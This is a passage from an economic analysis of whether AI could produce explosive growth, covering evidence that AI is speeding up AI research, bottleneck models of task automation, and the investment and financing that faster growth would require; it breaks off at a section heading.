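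Trammell shows that AI research faces the problem too, because no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at the same time. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings even if each parameter can take only two values. Storing them all is physically impossible, so researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. Training a model also involves steps that must happen in sequence. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run.

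Machine researchers can share code, records and context at once, without years of training, so switching from human to machine research could raise the limit a great deal in one jump. They might also develop better judgement about which experiments to run, which would speed up research without adding researchers. But copies of the same model make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

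He still expects that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but sees the limit as a reason to doubt confident dates. Nobody has a good estimate of the limit, so he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone runs such tests, a six-year singularity is an untested extrapolation from much smaller research teams.

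### Is AI speeding up AI research already?

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked there for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They examined internal data on model performance, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

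Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate is uncertain, and that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. On METR's main measure, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. The difference could mean that the measurements for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

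METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of it to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publication could help other AI developers move faster.

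Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 was more cautious. It said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The two comparisons differ slightly, because METR's headline figure is relative to Anthropic's past pace, while Anthropic's is relative to the pace it would have without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, research is about two thirds faster than it would be without AI's recent help, which fits the company's public wording.

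Another measure of the change is the share of the work that AI does. In the August report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga. An earlier internal test of Claude's judgement compared its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research projects. The choices matched 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

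None of these shares directly measures how much faster research goes. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part instant, their research goes at most twice as fast, however much code they produce. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that a large rise in code output can come with a much smaller rise in research speed, though this is his personal view and some colleagues dispute it. Asking staff how much faster they work doesn't settle the question either. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

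Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its work, and they are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole, although AI is taking over some components of the work while people remain involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

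Both statements could be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving its best model any faster. Faisal (2026) also notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying the process runs by itself. The October report addressed the overall pace directly, so it is better evidence of that pace than a remark in an interview, but it describes an earlier period, and the field changes within months.

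AI is probably speeding up AI research at one leading company, but by much less than models of explosive growth describe. A doubling of the pace could be the start of a self-reinforcing loop or a one-off gain that fades as ideas get harder to find. In a loop, the pace would keep rising even if the company stopped adding chips and staff. Because the company is adding both, a year of its data can't show which is happening.

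The effect on the wider economy would be modest unless the speed-up spread and kept growing. If every laboratory in the country doubled its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has done, productivity growth would at first rise from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, by Bloom and his co-authors' estimate. After five years, technology would be about 4 percent more productive than it would have been without the speed-up. A larger effect would require effective research to keep multiplying in fields where an experiment can mean growing a crop or treating patients, and where faster software shortens only part of the work.

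## What happens when some tasks cannot be automated?

A cancer laboratory might use AI to propose new drugs in an afternoon, but it would still have to test them on patients, which would take as long as before. How much these bottlenecks limit growth depends on how many tasks cannot be automated and on what people do once machines take over their old work.

### A chain of ten tasks

Take an economy of 100 workers, spread evenly over ten equally important tasks. Each task yields one unit, and total output is also 1. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, total output is the harmonic average of the ten task outputs:

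Y = 10 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

where y₁ is the output of the first task, and so on. A large y adds almost nothing to the sum in brackets and a small y adds a lot, so the scarcest tasks dominate the result.

Suppose machines now do eight of the ten tasks without limit and at no cost, so eight of the fractions fall to zero. If the 80 people who did those tasks stay where they are, the other two tasks still yield one unit each, and Y is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. If all 80 move to the two remaining tasks, each of those has 50 workers instead of 10 and yields five units. Y is then 10 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5), or 25.

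A fivefold rise over 20 years means growth of 8.4 percent a year, and a 25-fold rise means 17.5 percent. The difference comes entirely from people changing jobs, which is slow. A programmer needs years of training to become a nurse or an electrician, and many would never make the change. An economy would probably start near the lower figure and approach the higher one over decades, as new workers chose different careers. A calculation that assumes nobody changes jobs can therefore understate the long-run gain several times over, while one that assumes everyone moves at once overstates early growth.

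The table shows the highest output the economy could reach, starting from 1.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Most of the possible gain comes when machines take over the last few tasks. If workers move to the tasks that remain, the limit on the gain in output is a factor of 1 divided by the share of tasks left to people, raised to the power 1/(1 − elasticity of substitution between tasks). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same formula to AI research, where it gives the most research an economy could do with a fixed number of human researchers and unlimited computing.

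### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how uneven productivity growth affects prices, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces far more than one did then. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to rise roughly in line with everyone else's, and concert tickets become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people don't readily give up concerts for cheaper goods, they spend a growing share of their money on concerts.

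The same thing happens in the ten-task economy if eight tasks improve and workers stay in place.

| Output of each of the eight improving tasks | Total output | Share of spending on the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement in the eight tasks multiplies total output by 3.6, but the next adds only about 35 percent. Growth slows even though the machines keep improving at the same rate, because people spend a shrinking share of their income on what the machines make.

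Computers have followed this pattern, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The data date from 2024, so they leave out most of the recent boom in AI data centres.

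### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much of American growth since 1950 came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Official statistics don't record whether people or machines do a task, so the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, they took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

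The next step combines these estimates with official productivity figures:

1. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Moving people onto fewer tasks raises output per worker, as in the ten-task economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, losing 1.7 percent of human tasks a year accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 percent growth.
3. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for everything else, including people getting better at the tasks they kept.
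4. Total factor productivity nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital received 35 percent of income. Machines must therefore have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved at their historical pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity would have been 87 percent lower. The work that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that hardly any income went to it, and further growth would have depended on people.

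The 87 percent figure relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation happened at half the estimated pace, the calculation would show only that machines' lead was at least 0.1 points a year, instead of at least 3.6, and automation might explain almost none of the growth. The estimate has also changed between versions. In a January draft that used an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti put the lost growth at 134 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Growth plausibly depended on machines taking over new tasks, but the 87 percent is a rough estimate.

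### What the same model implies for the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model and let machines take over research tasks too. They fit the model to ChatGPT's estimates of automation and to capital's share of income since 1950, and take the rate at which ideas get harder to find from Bloom and his co-authors. They also assume people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year and the economy invests 20 percent of its output.

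If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

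The fast version begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the usual American rate, so its dates are better read as years since such a change begins. Growth takes about 20 years to reach almost 10 percent. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, describes a fast case from the same paper in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

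The slow result is also sensitive to how much AI helps research. In the January draft, income after 20 years was 4 percent above the old trend. When Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity, the gain rose to 22 percent.

They also consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, which they assume is a third of GDP, at once, without limit and at no cost. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. That seems small for such a large change, but the calculation holds all other work fixed. If the former cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the number of workers there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. Over ten years, this larger gain would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, compared with less than 2 if other work stayed fixed.

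### Cancer drugs and software

Bottlenecks also affect research itself, and some fields have far more of them than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Jones mostly uses an elasticity of substitution of one half, based on estimates he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their study compared teams made up of different people, so the elasticity between people and machines could be different.

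Equipment and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending. If all this equipment became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of it, such as computers but not centrifuges and telescopes, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference:

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Fastest possible research, compared with today |
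|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 percent of those tasks, the machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. All these figures assume that a laboratory can move its budget freely to whatever work remains, as in the 25-fold case above.

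Software is among the fields most favourable to automation, because nearly all of the work is cognitive. Developing a cancer drug involves finding a harmful mutation, working out the structure and function of the protein involved, finding a compound that blocks it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system, made predicting protein structures far faster, but Benjamin Jones notes that this alone has not sped up drug design very much. He doesn't estimate how many tasks AI could take over in each field. The gap between software and drug development could narrow if AI chose better compounds, so that researchers needed fewer trials, or if robots ran more of the experiments.

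When some tasks cannot be automated, bottlenecks in the wider economy limit the gains from rapid progress in one field, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. By Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's formula, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent if it did only what software does now. It would raise growth much more if it took over work that people now do.

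### Why the GATE model gives much faster growth

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model also includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, but it produces very different results. In this model, companies spend money on chips and AI research, and the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do. AI then raises output, which pays for more computing. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of them.

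Growth at this pace requires AI to take over tasks quickly, as well as a fast-growing number of AI workers. In the simple example with an elasticity of 0.6, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output at most 2.4-fold, even after all workers have moved to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20 percent a year would use up that gain in about five years, and could continue after that only if AI kept taking over more tasks.

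Epoch AI added three optional assumptions to make its model less extreme: AI companies earn only part of the value their research creates, so they invest less; investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks; and workers can't change tasks at all, as in the fivefold case. With all three switched on, world output still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year around full automation.

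The default run, without these restraints, already gives implausible results. It calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The run also projects world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand.

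These failures make GATE a poor guide to timing, but they don't refute its finding that growth would be very fast if AI took over a large share of tasks within a few years. The growth in the default run depends on enormous early investment that never happened, and the model's limits on research profits and investor confidence don't explain why. With both limits switched on, the model still puts 15 percent of world output into AI in its first year.

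Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation and uncertainty about the cost of robots, but can't identify the main one. They also see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That may be true, but if the model's predictions of what investors do are this far off, its estimates of the returns they would earn may also be wrong.

Benzell and Fradkin object that Epoch AI largely assumed the curve that links computing power to automation. The restrained version uses the same curve, so its fast growth adds little independent support. They also find it implausible that one elasticity applies to every pair of tasks, from trimming hedges to driving a bus, though they acknowledge that macroeconomists often make this assumption. Jones and Tonetti also assume a single elasticity.

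The two models also count tasks differently. According to Empiricrafting, GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks already automated, while Jones and Tonetti put the share at 81 percent in 2023, a figure that includes work that machines such as combine harvesters took over long ago. AI that could do 30 percent of the tasks in GATE might therefore take over a much smaller share of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list.

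### Does automation outrun the slowdown?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. But Jones and Tonetti's model and GATE both include them, and both allow explosive growth in some cases. The results differ mostly because tasks pass to machines at different speeds. If workers move to the remaining tasks and capital's share of income stays stable, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that

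growth in output per worker ≈ people's own improvement + (yearly percentage fall in the share of tasks left to people) ÷ (1 − elasticity)

The table shows how often the share of tasks left to people would have to halve to sustain a given growth rate if people did not get better at those tasks.

| Growth in output per worker | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | every 50 years | every 70 years | every 88 years |
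| 10% a year | every 10 years | every 15 years | every 18 years |
| 30% a year | every 4 years | every 5 years | every 7 years |

By ChatGPT's estimates, the share has halved about every 40 years since 1950.

Bottlenecks give firms a reason to automate faster, because the tasks that hold back output are the ones most worth automating. In *Data-Driven Automation*, firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data when tasks substitute poorly for one another. Automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect. This result holds only if every task can eventually be automated with more data and capital. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

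The last tasks to be automated could also be the hardest. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on rewiring old buildings and teaching kindergarten for at least several decades. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having people check AI's work will limit growth more than the cost of automation. If so, checking could remain a bottleneck long after AI has learned to do the work.

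Even a permanent bottleneck might not matter for a long time. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year. But people still do 19 percent of tasks today, by ChatGPT's estimate, and going from 19 to 3 percent would raise output per worker more than tenfold. A tenfold rise would mean growth of about 12 percent a year if it took 20 years, but 2.3 percent if it took a century, which is close to the growth rich countries already have. Growth in the coming decades therefore depends mainly on whether machines can take over the remaining tasks several times faster than they have since 1950.

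## How much investment would faster growth need, and who would supply it?

Before machines can take over more work, someone has to pay for them. An economy that grows at a steady rate normally has to enlarge its capital stock at the same rate and also replace whatever wears out. Turning round the growth formula for machine workers gives the share of output this takes:

share of output invested = capital-output ratio × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

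With a capital-to-output ratio of 3.5 and depreciation of 5 percent a year, growth of 2 percent a year requires investment of 3.5 × (2 + 5), or 24.5 percent of output.

| Growth per year | Share to invest at a ratio of 3.5 | At a ratio of 2.5 | At a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| 15% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 30% | more than all output | 87.5% | 52.5% |

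*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts private investment in the United States at about $5.4 trillion in 2025, or 18 percent of GDP. Government investment adds three or four percentage points, so the total is slightly below the 24.5 percent in the table, which uses round numbers. China has invested around 40 percent of its output for about two decades. With a ratio of capital to output of 3.5, that would support growth of 6.4 percent a year. To grow by 10 percent a year on the same investment share, a country needs a ratio of about 2.7, which is easier to achieve while it is still short of roads and factories. To grow by 10 percent a year at its present ratio, the United States would have to invest a larger share of its output than China does.

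The extra investment would come out of consumption. An economy that went from 2 to 15 percent growth would have to cut private and public consumption from 75.5 to 30 percent of output, a fall of 60 percent. Even if output grew by 15 percent a year from the first day, consumption would take almost eight years to reach the level it would have had at 2 percent growth. Moving to 5 percent growth would cut consumption by 14 percent at first, and it would take about five years to catch up.

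### Growing with less investment

Firms could use their capital for more hours a day. Many factories and offices stand empty at night, and machines run by AI would not need to stop. If firms got 25 percent more output from the same capital, the ratio of capital to output would fall from 3.5 to 2.8, and growth of 10 percent would require investing 42 percent of output instead of 52.5 percent. If the change took five years, it would also add about 4.5 percentage points a year to growth over that period. This gain could happen only once, and machines that run all night wear out sooner.

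Cheaper capital goods would also reduce the investment needed. If their prices halved relative to everything else, growth of 10 percent would require investment equal to about 26 percent of output. But prices would have to fall for buildings and power lines as well as chips. A shift towards computers would also raise depreciation, which increases the investment needed. If a quarter of the capital stock were computing equipment that lost 25 percent of its value each year, average depreciation would double to 10 percent, and growth of 10 percent would require investment equal to 70 percent of output.

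Growth could also come mostly from activities that need little capital. Suppose an economy producing 100 grows by 10, of which 8 comes from services that need only one dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Replacing old capital takes 17.5, the new services take 8 and the other 2 of growth takes 7, so the economy invests 32.5 percent of its output instead of 52.5 percent. Software and advice used to need little capital, but they fit this description less well now because AI versions of them need data centres.

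### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

Korinek and colleagues calculate how much extra capital AI would require by the start of 2030. Their paper, published by Anthropic's own institute, presents three scenarios for the American economy but gives no probabilities for them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | more than double |
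| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Net return on capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

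Capital grows faster than output in all three scenarios because when AI takes over a task, the firm spends money on computers instead of wages. In the extreme scenario, the capital-output ratio rises from 3.5 to about 4.1, whereas an economy short of savings would need it to fall.

How much capital firms get depends on the rental price, which is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. Without AI, this is 11.5 percent of the capital's value, of which 5 points cover wear and 6.5 are the owner's net return. AI makes firms want more capital at that price, so the price rises until owners supply enough. Korinek and colleagues assume a capital supply elasticity of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by about 3 percent when the rental price rises by 1 percent. In the extreme scenario, the rental price rises by about 16 percent, which raises the capital stock 56 percent above its no-AI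 path (1.16³ ≈ 1.56).

The value of 3 is a judgement, not a measurement. It is half of what earlier research on household wealth implies for the very long run, but more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the extra capital is mostly computing, which firms finance on world markets and build in a year or two. They also ran the extreme scenario with other values:

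| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited supply at the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21% | +32% | +37% | +43% |
| Capital stock | +34% | +56% | +67% | +82% |
| Average wage | −9% | +10% | +18% | +30% |
| Net return on capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The GDP gain falls from 43 to 21 percent as capital becomes harder to supply. Average growth between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would then be roughly 8 percent a year instead of 13 percent.

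Wages change much more. AI's productivity gain must go to workers or the owners of capital, and each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent. If capital is plentiful, competition among its owners keeps the rental price down and workers get the whole gain. If it is scarce, workers lose tasks to machines and the machines' owners collect more than the entire gain, so wages fall. The substantial scenario shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, and the average wage ranges from 5.6 percent above the no-AI path to 1.6 percent below it.

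Even with an elasticity of 3, total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, and pay in other jobs is 34 percent higher. The gain in other jobs depends on leaving out robots. Capable robots would compete with the builders and nurses whose labour becomes scarce in this scenario, and firms would need still more capital to buy the robots. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely for this reason.

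### Could anyone finance the extreme scenario?

Korinek and colleagues do not model how people decide to save, and they allow some of the money to come from abroad. Their results imply $66 trillion of extra capital in the extreme scenario, about twice the yearly GDP of the economy without AI. This calculation uses GDP from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios. The guide gives GDP of $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario, which implies about $33.5 trillion without AI. The extra capital is $16 trillion in the substantial scenario and under $3 trillion in the modest one.

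In the extreme scenario, the country would invest about three quarters of its output from mid-2026 to 2030, by a rough calculation that includes replacement and ordinary growth. If the owners of capital reinvested everything they earned, their capital would grow at the net rate of return, which is only 8.3 percent a year at the end of the period. Workers or foreigners would have to supply the rest. The total investment is close to the yearly AI investment implied by the GATE model in 2025, when investors actually invested far less.

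The $66 trillion figure may well be too high, though. The scenario assumes that AI's work costs about 45 cents for each dollar of wages it replaces. If AI were much cheaper, the same automation would need less capital. The model also assumes that all capital lasts about 20 years. A chip that lasts four years has to generate enough income to cover its price much sooner, so a smaller stock of chips can supply the same value of work each year.

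Another omission has the opposite effect. Korinek and colleagues plan to link the return on capital to economic growth, as standard theory does, and note that this could raise the return substantially. Some economists who reviewed the paper told them that the extreme case is better read as a thought experiment. That seems too dismissive of the case's GDP growth, but it is a fair description of its capital stock.

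### What companies are spending

Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, do most of the spending on AI data centres. Their combined results in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) show that they invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. The new total is around 2.3 percent of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. Wachter and Wachter estimate that investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP.

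None of the four companies has published a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in total that year. If they spent that much each year from 2027 to 2029, their total from mid-2026 would be about $3.4 trillion before subtracting wear, roughly what the modest scenario needs and about a fifth of what the substantial one needs. Other firms will invest too, but current plans fall far short of what the extreme scenario needs.

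Much of the spending buys short-lived equipment. About 65 percent of Google's investment in computing infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, spending of $730 billion a year can maintain a stock of about $2.9 trillion but not increase it, because all of the money would go on replacement.

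Until recently the companies could pay for this from their own profits. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion over the latest 12 months. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) puts the companies' borrowing for AI at around $500 billion since 2024.

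Outside investors also supply money that may not appear in the companies' investment figures. Meta is putting up only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. Some of Oracle's customers buy their own chips and install them in Oracle's data centres, according to Wachter and Wachter.

### Reading future growth from spending plans

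Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investment professional, use spending by the same four companies and Oracle to infer how much growth the companies expect. They reason that managers who don't want to lose money will invest this much only if they expect AI to become far more productive.

1. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that only replaced worn-out capital, and a quarter wears out each year, they had $620 billion of capital.
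2. Actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including $1,090 billion in 2027.
3. In the model, the most profitable amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity multiplies by x, the firms need 620x of capital, and must also replace a quarter of it each year.
4. Solving for x gives (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7.

The AI sector produced about 3 percent of GDP before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

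| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The "singularity" scenario in the bottom row adds an average of 8.3 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030, and nothing in it becomes infinite.

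Only the first row comes from the spending data. The other two depend on the assumed coin tosses, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. The paper's evidence therefore supports a gain of about 5 percent but provides little basis for judging gains of 20 or 58 percent.

Even the 5 percent figure measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were in the 1990s when they laid too much optical fibre. Each company may also be investing as though it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. But cautious managers might be investing too little.

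The estimate also depends on future spending. If the five firms spent $500 billion in 2027 instead of $1,090 billion, the formula would give a productivity gain of 2.1 times and about 3.5 percent of extra GDP. Slower depreciation of 15 percent a year would lower the gain to 2.2 times. So far the companies have slightly exceeded the paper's forecasts, which put the 2026 spending of the four largest at $690 billion.

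Wachter and Wachter also assume that investors around the world will supply any amount of money at a fixed return, which makes growth too easy to achieve in their model. They assume, too, that AI leaves productivity in the rest of the economy unchanged. This may make their growth estimate too low, because a drug company that uses AI well would add to GDP outside the AI sector.

### Interest rates, saving and foreign money

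A country can invest only what its households, firms and government save, plus what foreigners lend it or invest there. Raising American growth from 2 to 5 percent a year at today's capital-output ratio would require additional investment of 10.5 percent of GDP, or about $3.3 trillion a year. That is four and a half times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

Expecting fast growth makes people less willing to save. Someone who will be much richer in ten years has little reason to go without things now, so borrowers have to offer more. A standard rule of thumb in economics is

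real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth in consumption per person × dislike of uneven consumption

If impatience is 2 percent and the last term is one, consumption growth of 2 percent a year implies an interest rate of 4 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies a rate of 12 percent. AI investment could continue at rates that high if AI earned enough to pay them, but they would stop much other investment, such as housing, and make government debt much more expensive.

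Wachter and Wachter find a far smaller effect. In their model, the interest rate on safe debt rises by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, depending on the scenario, if people are moderately averse to risk. The rise is small because, after 2030, further jumps in productivity have only a 4 percent chance each year, and people save more to guard against uncertainty. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points, but only once AI makes up the whole economy. Faster growth would also make the American government's debt easier to repay, which they estimate could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in its borrowing costs.

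Bond investors were not expecting explosive growth in May 2026, when 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded 2.7 percent. By the rule of thumb, that yield implies hardly any acceleration in growth. Investors could still have thought that explosive growth was possible but unlikely, or that most of the gains would go to other people.

Borrowing for AI may already be raising interest rates somewhat. Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, reports that the largest data-centre companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were on course to issue far more in 2026. Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve thinks this is part of why borrowing costs have risen. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, explains that investors who buy these bonds have less money for Treasury bonds, so the Treasury has to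 pay higher interest. The argument is sound, but neither article separates the effect of AI from the effect of the government's own heavy borrowing.

Foreign money could help finance the investment in one country. A small economy can borrow as much as it likes at the world interest rate, which is the "unlimited supply" case in Korinek and colleagues' results. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so borrowing on this scale would push up the world rate. And if AI raised the return on capital everywhere, every country would want to borrow at the same time. The world as a whole has no outside lender, so it would have to fund the investment from its own saving, which is only a little over a quarter of its output.

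### What a funding squeeze would do

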